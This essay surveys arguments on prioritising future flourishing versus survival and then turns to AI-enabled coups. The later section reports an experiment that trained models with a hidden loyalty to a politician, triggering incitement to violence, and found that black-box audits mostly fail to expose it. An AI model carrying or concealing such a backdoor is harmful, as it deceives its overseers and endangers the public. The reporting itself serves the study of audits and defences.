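These people might expect exactly the same results from any project they could fund. Their scores differ because 1% of the shortfall is 0.1 units for the first person and 9.9 units for the third. The third should therefore rate work on Flourishing as 99 times less tractable than the first does, since a project that adds 0.1 units closes a much smaller share of her shortfall. If she uses a general guess about tractability instead, the work will look better merely because she imagines a more wonderful future. And if the best future were worth more than 10,000 units, a surviving future worth 10 would fall within 0.1 points of zero and count as a catastrophe.

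In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays in the series, said this way of scoring has a "missing mood". A future might achieve only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value and still be wildly better than the world today. Whether the rest of that value matters as much as the model implies depends on moral questions that can't be settled by calculation.

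The model also assumes that *F* is positive. In the EA Forum discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a reader objected that surviving could be bad, for instance if people created huge numbers of suffering digital minds. MacAskill agreed, and said this was part of why he works on the area. Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill left negative futures out to keep the argument focused, and did not think them very unlikely. Because *F* is an average, it can be positive even when many futures are negative. If half of all surviving futures are worth 0.20 and the other half −0.18, *F* is 0.01, and with *S* at 0.8 the ratio is again 396. But in that case people should probably concentrate on avoiding the terrible futures before trying to perfect the good ones.

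### Which worlds get saved?

So far the calculation has treated *F* as the same in worlds that people rescue and worlds that were never in danger. MacAskill and Trammell think rescued worlds will usually be worse. If a catastrophe would have happened without someone's work, that suggests the world was badly run.

They imagine two equally likely kinds of world. A well-run world has *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe. A badly run world has *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. The average risk is 20% and the average *F* is 10%. Suppose someone learns that only her intervention prevented a catastrophe. The probability that she lives in a badly run world is now

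(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.95,

so the *F* she should expect is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Raising *S* does about a fifth as much good as it seemed to. The effect is slightly larger if *F* is an average over surviving futures, as in the model. More of the well-run worlds survive, so *F* starts at 12%.

One rescue in twenty takes place in a well-run world, but those rescues provide half of the total value. So the discount depends heavily on which worlds an intervention saves. A safety technique that only a careful company would use might mostly save well-run worlds, in which case the discount should not apply.

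Some things that raise the risk of catastrophe may also make the future better if we survive. One commenter on MacAskill's post thought that competition between companies and countries raises the risk from AI but has historically done a great deal of good. A world under a single ruler might be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish. MacAskill agreed about the history, with caveats, but doubted that it would carry over to a world with advanced AI, where scientific progress might no longer distinguish free societies from others. He felt "really torn" about centralisation. Another commenter thought that the danger depends largely on how hard alignment is, which is weak evidence about how good the future would be. MacAskill answered that if one person's work made the difference to survival, then alignment was possible and the rest of the world had not done enough to achieve it, which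 is a bad sign about that world.

His answer is plausible but does not establish a fivefold discount, because he and Trammell chose the figures for illustration. They also give a counterexample in which AI algorithms can become far more efficient than today's. Takeover is then more likely because capabilities will rise faster, but survivors can also create more value with the same computing power.

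High risk in later centuries also lowers the expected value of a rescue. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that pessimism about existential risk reduces the value of fighting it. If the risk is 20% in every century, civilisation can expect to survive four centuries, and removing this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 1% in every century, removing this century's risk raises the expectation from 99 centuries to 100, so the gain is again one century. When a reader told MacAskill that lasting security matters more than surviving this century, he replied that later risk lowers the value of *S* and *F* equally. That is correct if *L* is independent of both. But a narrow escape this century is some evidence that the danger will continue, which would further reduce the value of raising *S*.

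### Projects that change both

A single project can also raise one factor and lower the other. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi separate the two effects. If an action changes *S*₀ to *S*₁ and *F*₀ to *F*₁, its total effect is

(*S*₁ − *S*₀)*F*₀ + *S*₁(*F*₁ − *F*₀).

In one example, a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. The first term is +0.01*F*₀ and the second is −0.05*F*₀, so the world government does harm overall, although someone who cared only about survival would support it.

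Alignment might raise both factors. The alignment researcher who objected to MacAskill's figures on risk had assumed that success would probably bring near-optimal flourishing and failure would kill everyone, which puts *F* close to 1. If *F* is 0.95 and *S* is 0.8, the shortfall in Flourishing is only about a fifth as large a problem as the risk to survival. He and MacAskill therefore disagree more about whether a society that survives will converge on good values than about the danger of AI.

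### Who already works on each problem?

MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, adjusting for the quality of the labour and money. They expect the gap to last, because most people do not want to die and will spend more to prevent catastrophes as the danger becomes obvious. The US government assumes that its citizens would pay about $10 million for each statistical life saved, which implies that they would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them. By contrast, hardly anyone feels strongly about how people will use resources outside the solar system.

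Some readers doubted that the wish to survive would lead to much action. One pointed out that people often neglect their own interests when protecting them takes foresight. Another compared the race to build AI to a tragedy of the commons, in which a company that holds back does not stop its rivals. MacAskill somewhat disagreed but thought this plausible. If these readers are right, survival will stay more neglected than the trillion-dollar figure suggests.

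The neglectedness of Flourishing, like Finnveden's figure, depends on whose work is counted. Bentham's Bulldog says about ten people specifically try to secure a near-best future, but he accepts that others, such as campaigners for justice, may help without aiming at one. Many people also work to protect democracy. MacAskill and Trammell suggest looking for neglected problems within such crowded fields, such as AI-enabled military coups.

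### How much could more work achieve?

MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival. They say this is their least certain figure, and that if their case fails, it is probably because this guess is wrong.

Their reasons for pessimism are partly political. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, and a company can pay for alignment research, without anyone else's agreement. Settling the rights of digital minds and the ownership of distant resources requires laws and perhaps treaties, and people may resist changes that leave them worse off. The lack of public interest that makes these problems neglected also makes them harder to solve. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would struggle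 to agree on anything that locked in particular values. Some of this work could also take too long. MacAskill and Trammell think it looks more promising if AI that matches humans across the board is at least three years away.

Kwa argues that tractability rarely varies as much as importance or neglectedness. If each doubling of resources solves 10% of a baseline problem, a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to be 10% solved. Kwa thinks that 1,000 times the resources would give humanity a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars, which suggests that even this problem is not ten times less tractable than the baseline. One doubling would almost completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and few important problems are that easy. The tractability of most problems should therefore lie within a hundredfold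 range.

Kwa excludes problems that nobody has a plan for attacking, such as teleportation. Commenters added that the assumption of logarithmic returns can fail in very neglected fields. One argued that raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic would have achieved almost nothing, because nobody could make and distribute billions of doses for that amount. Another had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and could not find any organisation to fund.

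MacAskill and Trammell rely most on the record of AI safety. A decade earlier, there was almost nowhere to work on AI takeover apart from the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MacAskill and Trammell were very sceptical of the field early on, but now say they were wrong, since dozens of organisations can use money and staff. They expect work on Flourishing to develop in the same way if people start with "baby" versions of its problems. For example, rules for mining asteroids might set precedents for distant galaxies, and decisions about what values to give current AI might help with superintelligence.

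A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether AI safety work had made anyone safer. The growth of AI safety shows that a neglected field can develop the capacity to absorb people and money. It is weaker evidence of tractability, which measures how much each extra researcher reduces the risk. AI safety is also a favourable example, because people are more likely to remember speculative fields that grew than ones that led nowhere.

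### Are the two in the same ballpark?

MacAskill and Trammell say that the differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, and conclude that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority as Survival", but multiplying their ranges gives a different impression.

| Flourishing relative to survival | Least favourable | Middle | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1.9 | 100 | 9,801 |
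| Neglectedness | 10 | about 30 | 100 |
| Tractability | 1/100 | about 1/30 | 1/10 |
| Product | 0.19 | about 100 | about 98,000 |

If the last two factors cancel, the 100-fold difference in scale remains, so the middle estimates, taken at face value, make one more person's work on Flourishing about 100 times as valuable as one more person's work on survival. The claim that the two are "at least in the same ballpark" is consistent with this but far more modest, and it makes sense only if they expect their numbers to be badly wrong. They also recommend a mix of both kinds of work, and say that personal fit will often decide which one someone should choose.

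Tractability is the score most likely to contain a large error. For the middle estimate to fall to 1, Flourishing would have to be about 3,000 times less tractable than survival, rather than about 30 times. Kwa's hundredfold range seems to rule that out, but Vaintrob shows how the range can mislead when comparing a broad problem with a narrow one. Suppose a charity plans to vaccinate 100 people, then redefines its goal to include 100,000 more people in a war zone it cannot reach. The problem is now about 1,000 times as important and just as neglected. If the charity assumes that tractability has fallen at most a hundredfold, its programme looks at least ten times better, even though it will still vaccinate only the original 100 people.

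The shortfall in Flourishing includes every way in which the future could be worse than the best feasible one. MacAskill and Trammell argue that the areas they highlight, such as rules for space, are not hopelessly intractable. But those areas make up an unknown part of the shortfall, while the 100-fold figure for scale covers all of it. If people today can influence only 1% of the shortfall, the relevant ratio of scale falls from 100 to 1. Part of the risk to survival is also out of reach, as Vaintrob notes about technical alignment research, so the scale of both problems needs correcting, but nobody has estimated the correction for either.

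MacAskill and Trammell's best answer is that when so little is known about tractability, it is worth funding research to find out. This supports some research on Flourishing even if you think it will probably prove intractable, but it does not yet justify moving most resources away from survival. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* welcomed MacAskill and Assadi's suggestions for other things to work on, but similarly complained that they had not directly argued that working on these would do more good in expectation than concentrating on existential risk.

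Vaintrob thinks preparing for an intelligence explosion is currently more pressing than work on any one of its parts, but mostly for reasons that do not come from multiplying the three factors. For comparisons with alignment, she suggests estimating something more concrete, such as how much value a new research group on such preparation would produce within three years compared with a similar project.

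## Will the effects last, and by whose values are they good?

MacAskill and Trammell count only what happens from 2100 onward, so in their model an action matters only if its effect lasts and would not have happened anyway. Suppose a reform makes life slightly better but has a 10% chance of being reversed each century. On average it lasts about ten centuries, or one millionth of the billion years they consider. And if other people would have introduced the same reform thirty years later, introducing it early adds only thirty years of benefit, however long the reform lasts.

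According to the "washing out" objection, the effects of nearly everything people do today will fade over time. People who raise this objection usually make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. If they are right, work on survival should come first, even if survivors will achieve only a tenth of what they could.

MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that this exception does not cover AI takeover, because an AI that disempowered or killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. Preventing a takeover therefore helps in the long run only if human civilisation would be better than the AI's, which is a prediction about quality. Someone willing to make that prediction has no obvious reason not to predict whether the world would go better under American or Chinese dominance. A defender could reply that the gap between human and AI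 values is wider than the gap between American and Chinese values, and easier to judge. Even the exception for extinction is weaker if the species or aliens that might replace humanity would do just as well, in which case MacAskill thinks preventing extinction might be worth 75% less.

### How values and institutions could last

MacAskill looks for effects that might easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change the future's expected value in a predictable direction. He takes his preferred definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run form was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. The feature can still change after that. For example, if one country's victory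 in the race to superintelligence rules out half of the possible futures, that is lock-in even if the country later rewrites all its laws.

Until now, rulers have died, their heirs have disagreed with them, and officials have reinterpreted their rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how AI could remove these limits. A dominant government could train an AI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then give it authority over military and police robots. The government would store copies of the AI in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all. Because AI systems may drift as they learn, the government could also periodically reload the original and check that the working versions still had the same goals. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could inspect the other's AI closely enough.

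MacAskill adds other mechanisms. A dictator could live indefinitely, or staff his government with digital copies of himself. People could design their successors to share their values, which would leave a dictatorship with little need for police. They could also edit their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable. The usual causes of upheaval might also disappear, since there would be no disruptive inventions once people had discovered nearly everything, and no foreign rivals if one power ruled the world.

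A regime would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Their rule can last forever only if the risk of losing power keeps falling. If that risk stayed at 10% per stage, they would have a 35% chance of completing ten stages, though by then they would have ruled for more than 10,000 years. If it started at 10% and halved at each stage, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

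MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. If so, a project's effect only has to survive until someone locks it in, rather than for a billion years unaided. For example, an AI company's policy of refusing to help with coups might have a 5% chance of disappearing each year, which gives it a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. But this is mainly a reason to think that something could last. It is much harder to show that a particular project would make what lasts better, and the technology that makes good institutions permanent would work equally well for bad ones.

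### Is the outcome already settled?

Work can also be wasted because the result was already settled. In Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato compare two campaigns for a council bill, each with even odds of success. In one, the councillors are undecided. In the other, the mayor has decided and the councillors will follow him, but the campaigner doesn't know what he decided. Lobbying is much more useful when the councillors are undecided.

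In their model, *q* is the true chance of success, and a unit of effort shifts its log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), by a fixed amount α. This raises *q* by about α*q*(1 − *q*), which is largest when *q* is 0.5. For someone who is unsure what *q* is, the expected gain is

α[*m*(1 − *m*) − Var(*q*)],

where *m* is the average of her estimates. With undecided councillors, *q* is 0.5 and the gain is 0.25α. If the mayor has decided and *q* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.99, the average is still 0.5, but the gain is only 0.0099α, about 25 times smaller.

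Moorhouse applies this to the chance that a surviving civilisation reaches a mostly-great future, meaning one at least half as good as the best feasible future. He thinks the true chance is most likely very close to zero, with about a 10% probability that it lies between 0.1 and 0.95 and a small probability that success is nearly certain. This uncertainty reduces the expected gain from work on flourishing by about 60%, compared with being sure that the chance equals its average. The reduction is smaller for work on survival because people know more about the chance of survival. Narrow escapes from nuclear war suggest that survival isn't guaranteed, and humanity's record so far shows that it is possible with current technology. Accounting for uncertainty therefore makes work on survival look about twice as good relative to work on flourishing.

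A factor of two is small compared with the hundredfold ranges in MacAskill and Trammell's estimates, and Moorhouse is wary of drawing big conclusions from it. The model also assumes that α doesn't depend on how likely success is. If great futures are unlikely mainly because hardly anyone has tried to bring them about, early work might shift the odds unusually far, and the penalty would be too large.

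### How good is a decent future?

People who agree on every forecast can still rank projects differently if their moral views differ. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like, with no war, a restored natural world and very little animal suffering. Someone with an easygoing view would say this world captures most of the value the future could have, but MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that it probably captures only a small part.

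They define the value of a future through gambles. If a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, then the utopia has less than half the value of the best future. They admit that valuing the utopia this low is unintuitive, but think most plausible moral theories lead to it.

One reason is scale. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, and 20 billion galaxies are within reach, an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way achieves one 20-billionth of the possible value. Another reason is that a single mistake could ruin a future that its inhabitants love. They might own digital minds that ought to be free, or fill the universe with blissful beings that have no knowledge or friendships, and never suspect that anything was wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating value as the product of several factors,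 each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on five factors is then worth 0.59, and if one score drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.07. Averaging the scores would give 0.74, so the result depends heavily on the choice to multiply.

A natural reply is that value levels off, so that once there are enough happy people, adding more makes little difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most versions of this view still set a high bar for a mostly-great future. If value levels off for the universe as a whole, humanity's share is probably so small that the value we add is almost proportional to the resources we use. If good and bad things level off separately, a tiny amount of suffering can cancel much of the good. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star is already halfway to the limit. Then in a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, one star system's worth of misery would be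 enough to rule out a mostly-great future.

The easygoing view holds if the limit is fairly low, applies only to the difference humanity makes, and applies after the bad is subtracted from the good. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this a narrow and implausible set of views. But the number of rival theories does not show how likely each is to be true, and many people would treat their reluctance to take the coin flip as evidence for the easygoing view. In the *S* × *F* model, if the chance of survival (*S*) and the average value of surviving futures (*F*) are both 0.8, Flourishing and survival are equal in scale, compared with Flourishing being 36 times larger when *F* is 0.1.

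### One choice, several moral views

MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia, meaning the worst feasible future. The table shows how both plans score under three moral views, using MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustrative values, with extinction worth 0 and a near-best future worth 1.

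| Moral view | Common-sense utopia | Dystopia | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value is proportional to resources | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Good and bad both level off | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Good levels off, bad does not | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

The last row is close to a suffering-focused view, which puts preventing terrible futures first. People with such views may doubt that raising the chance of survival is good, since survivors could spread suffering to other stars. They have more reason to work on keeping spite out of AI systems.

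Someone unsure which of these views is right cannot just average the rows. Multiplying every number in one row by 1,000 would not change how the options rank under that view, but it would make that view dominate the average. MacAskill and Moorhouse tried several ways of putting the views on a common scale. Giving extinction and the best future the same values on every view strongly favours the cautious plan, while comparing the views in pairs, according to what they agree on, favours the ambitious one.

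On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing. Extinction is still terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the billions of empty years afterwards do not make it worse. The cautious plan is probably better on this view, since it gives living people a 95% chance of a good future and the ambitious plan gives them 70%. Rules for distant galaxies matter little unless people now alive will live long enough to use them. Many people with person-affecting views think it is bad to create a miserable being but not good to create a happy one, so they can still care a great deal about digital minds.

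Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades would rank interventions similarly. Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* notes that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might be enough to justify concern about AI's largest risks. Reducing the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points saves about eight million lives in expectation, not counting future generations. Preventing an AI-assisted coup also helps people alive now. A near-term view therefore counts heavily against some non-alignment work, such as planning how to divide up other galaxies, but much less against the rest.

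### Would people with powerful AI come to agree?

Great futures could be a narrow target and still be likely if people aim at them. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for those arrangements. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse say they think that most people with power are unlikely to come to hold accurate moral views and act on them, even in good conditions.

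People today agree that health and wealth are good partly because these help with almost any goal. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values knowledge and friendship can both support building a hospital. Once they can design new kinds of minds, the first may want to create beings in permanent bliss, an outcome the second considers nearly worthless. Moral progress is also weak evidence that values converge, because people judge the past by the values that happened to win. And slaves and women could campaign for their own rights, but chickens cannot, and developers could design digital minds never to complain.

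Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, which would help if most bad values come from mistakes, as one of Barnes's commenters thought. But people with different starting points could reach different conclusions without making mistakes, and many would not want advice that challenged their values. Great wealth might not make people much more generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion their fortunes could earn. People who had everything else they wanted might give the rest to others or spend it on glorifying themselves.

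The difficulty remains whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may seem so alien that people who learn them are unmoved. If there are none, there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same moral views on reflection. This argument is strongest if only a narrow range of futures would be great, because if many kinds would be, rough agreement would be enough.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia near home, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. The majority can take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both get nearly everything they want. Trade is much less useful when both sides want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes. It fails if a small group holds all the power and nobody in it has the right values, or if a majority bans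 what a minority values most. People might also threaten to create things that others hate in order to win concessions. MacAskill once thought that futures in which humanity survives would achieve less than 1% of their potential on average. Arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

A more recent idea is that people could trade by giving up what only they want for something they all want a little. The main example in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Everyone values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times more than a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, and doesn't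 value other people's simulations at all. Acting alone, each person makes simulations and gets 1 unit of value. If they all create flourishing civilisations instead, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 units.

This works only if the number of people exceeds the ratio between the two preferences, here 1,000, so it is an argument for sharing power widely. A dictator with the same preferences would make only simulations. But each person would do slightly better by keeping one galaxy for simulations while everyone else cooperates, which yields 999.999 + 1 = 1,000.999 units. A voluntary contract that requires every signature collapses if one person refuses, and if it requires only 90%, people are tempted to let others contribute. Forethought therefore prefers governments that can tax people to fund what they vote for.

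The result depends on people's preferences. If people devote a fixed fraction of their resources to shared causes whatever the price, as they often seem to do today, coordination changes nothing. If personal desires are easy to satisfy, a dictator may spend more on shared goods, because there is only one person to satisfy first. Agreement can also be harmful, for instance if people share a wish to punish wrongdoers cruelly.

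### What if nobody can tell?

Even someone with settled moral views may not know whether a project does good on balance. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. Holding a door open for a stranger may change whom they meet and which children are later born, but we have no reason to expect those changes to be good rather than bad, so they cancel out in expectation. This is simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a treaty on space mining might prevent a dangerous land grab, or it might give an authoritarian government time to catch up.

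DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the problem is worse, because people have not thought of many of the consequences that matter. For example, suppose the foreseeable effects of a project are worth +8, and those nobody has thought of could reasonably have an expected value anywhere from −50 to +50. The total expected value could then reasonably be anywhere from −42 to +58. Adding one certain unit of good would not settle whether the project is better than doing nothing, although it would if the two were tied. DiGiovanni concludes that people who care impartially about all consequences should suspend judgement. His argument also applies to alignment research, so it does not favour alignment over other work.

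The dispute is unresolved. DiGiovanni (2026) asked readers for direct critiques in *Cluelessness*, and Tremlett and Aldred offered $7,000 in prizes for essays and comments, plus up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry, in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026). One existing reply, from Greaves and MacAskill, treats unawareness as ordinary uncertainty, for instance by adding a catch-all possibility for everything nobody has thought of. But this still requires an estimate of how good or bad the catch-all is likely to be. Setting that value to zero is convenient, but DiGiovanni would call it arbitrary.

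Another reply is to choose robust actions, ones that look good across many forecasts and moral views. Preventing a sadistic dictatorship passes this test more easily than promoting one theory of wellbeing. This approach handles disagreement about known possibilities well, but it cannot show that an action is robust against possibilities that haven't been considered.

Many writers also recommend keeping options open. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* applies this to space, where a country that seized the solar system's resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose there are two ways to divide those resources, one worth 100 and the other 0, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing now is worth 50 on average. Waiting until people have an 80% chance of choosing correctly is worth 80, minus whatever the delay loses. But if a clique takes power in the meantime and has only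 a 40% chance of choosing correctly, waiting is worth at most 40. So the value of keeping an option open depends on who will use it. Some options may also be worth closing early, such as the option to torture digital minds. DiGiovanni doubts that keeping options open is robustly good, since it too has consequences that nobody has foreseen.

Spreading effort across several kinds of work protects against a single bad forecast or mistaken moral view. It also makes sense if the first few people in a field achieve more than later ones. But if nobody can tell whether any of the projects is good on balance, combining them does not make the answer clearer.

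Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. They argue that this favours near-term work over work for the distant future. The main objection is that the method can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. A person with such preferences might pay to swap each option for the next and end up where she started, but poorer. Kollin and colleagues answer that a natural extension of their method to sequences of choices avoids this. Bracketing would not necessarily exclude work on AI, since a takeover or a coup within twenty years would harm people alive today, but it would make work whose only benefits lie in other galaxies much harder to justify.

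## How can AI be kept from concentrating power?

Preventing a dictatorship is worthwhile on almost any of these moral views. Alignment alone does not prevent one, and may make one easier to set up, because obedient machines could replace the soldiers and officials who might desert a ruler. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he sent soldiers to the parliament, but many held back from using force. Lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. Robots that reliably obeyed the president could have kept the lawmakers out.

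AI would also reduce the number of people who need to know about a plot. If each accomplice has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, a plot with 50 accomplices stays secret only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), while a plot with five stays secret 77% of the time. After a coup, workers can't bring down the new regime by striking if AI already does their jobs. The plotters would also have few people left to restrain the AI, so their coup could end in an AI takeover if the AI turns out to be misaligned.

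### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three routes to this danger. The most visible is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A president might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that answer to him personally, regardless of the law. Forethought suggests rules that AI must follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Developers would test whether their systems comply, and would limit what even senior executives can do with them. The rules must be in place before a leader has a robot army, because a leader who already has one can rewrite them. They also offer little protection if a leader changes the law first and then acts within it.

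An AI model can also be secretly loyal to a person or group. Someone at an AI company, or a foreign spy, could train a model to behave normally until an army depends on it, and then to help that person or group at a decisive moment. The proposed remedy is to audit models for hidden loyalties before anyone relies on them.

Finally, even without tampering, a few people at the top of a company or government might gain power through exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. The remedy is to share access and oversight. Several branches of government would supervise the systems, the military would buy AI from more than one supplier, and developers would disclose enough for outsiders to notice problems.

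Having several suppliers helps only if the loyal systems can stop the disloyal ones. Suppose an army has three suppliers, and each supplier's AI has an independent 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty. If plotters need all three systems, their chance of having them is 0.1%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. If any one system is enough, the chance rises to 27%. The chances may not be independent, since the suppliers might train on the same data or take orders from the same president.

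### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

An early test of such audits was discouraging. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to favour a particular politician. The model encouraged violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, but in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger.

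Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty from outside, for example by asking the model about it or by writing the first words of its answer. All five of their basic techniques failed every time when the auditor didn't know which politician the model served, even if the auditor knew the trigger. When the auditor knew the politician's name, no technique worked on these three models in more than 17% of attempts.

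Even a low success rate could be useful, because auditors can try many times and the list of people who could plant a loyalty is fairly short. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 30 independent attempts will expose the loyalty 96% of the time. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples with at least seven times as much ordinary data, no technique worked in more than 3% of attempts, though the loyalty still appeared in more than half of the conversations designed to trigger it.

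Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data for suspicious content, and it picked out harmful examples even when they were rare, though with more false alarms. An outside auditor would need access to that data, but companies guard it closely, and a plotter inside the company might tamper with it. Inspecting a model's internals may also help, since auditors in earlier experiments found some hidden goals that way.

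Forethought suggests that regulators require companies to show that their most advanced models have no hidden goals. It also suggests testing whether a secretly loyal AI could sabotage the audits themselves. These tests become more important as auditors rely more on AI.

### Who decides what AI refuses?

AI that refuses to help seize power would act like the reluctant soldiers in Seoul. Forethought wants developers to write this refusal into the documents that govern their models' behaviour, and cites a passage in Claude's constitution about preserving important societal structures. AI should clearly refuse to falsify an election count, but it is harder to say what it should do if a government asks for help postponing an election under an emergency law. Refusing could obstruct a legitimate government, while helping could end a democracy. Refusals also offer little protection against someone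 who can retrain the model.

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who should set such limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and it refused. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its own staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

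A federal appeals court upheld that decision in September by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In a separate case that summer, a judge in California had found that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism.

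The majority's concern is a serious objection to AI that refuses. A company that decides what a country's army can do has power that no voter gave it, and a secret refusal can be as dangerous as a secret loyalty. But if AI has to do anything lawful, the law is people's only protection. The best answer is probably for companies to publish what their models refuse to do and for legislators to write the most important refusals into law.

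So far, legislators have mostly focused on other dangers. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. It would also require that operators can supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. These requirements would help prevent accidents, but not a coup led by a commander. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in several rival proposals.

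### Could AI researchers refuse instead?

Researchers might refuse to help with a power grab even if the AI they build would obey. Forethought proposes a coalition of machine-learning researchers, similar to an informal union, who agree on a few uncontroversial red lines. For example, members might work on a government project only if they can verify that its AI has to follow US law and refuse to help with blatant power grabs. They could boycott a company that crossed a line. Members would each pledge individually, which might avoid antitrust problems. The coalition would also advise whistleblowers.

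Researchers tried a weaker version during the Pentagon dispute. Staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported just over 200 signatures, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported almost a thousand. Google signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes fighting the deal from inside while senior managers insisted that the company would not give in.

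An employer can easily ignore a letter if its signers will stay whatever the answer, but a threat of mass departure is far stronger. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. He was back within five days. This shows how much leverage AI staff can have, but they used it to defeat the board that was supposed to oversee him.

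DeepMind's London staff are now seeking formal power. In November 2026, two unions asked a UK government body to order a ballot that would bind the company (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). This right would help employees who object to a project, but it would stop the project only if too few others were willing to do the work. It would also become less valuable as AI takes over more research.

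### Who controls the companies?

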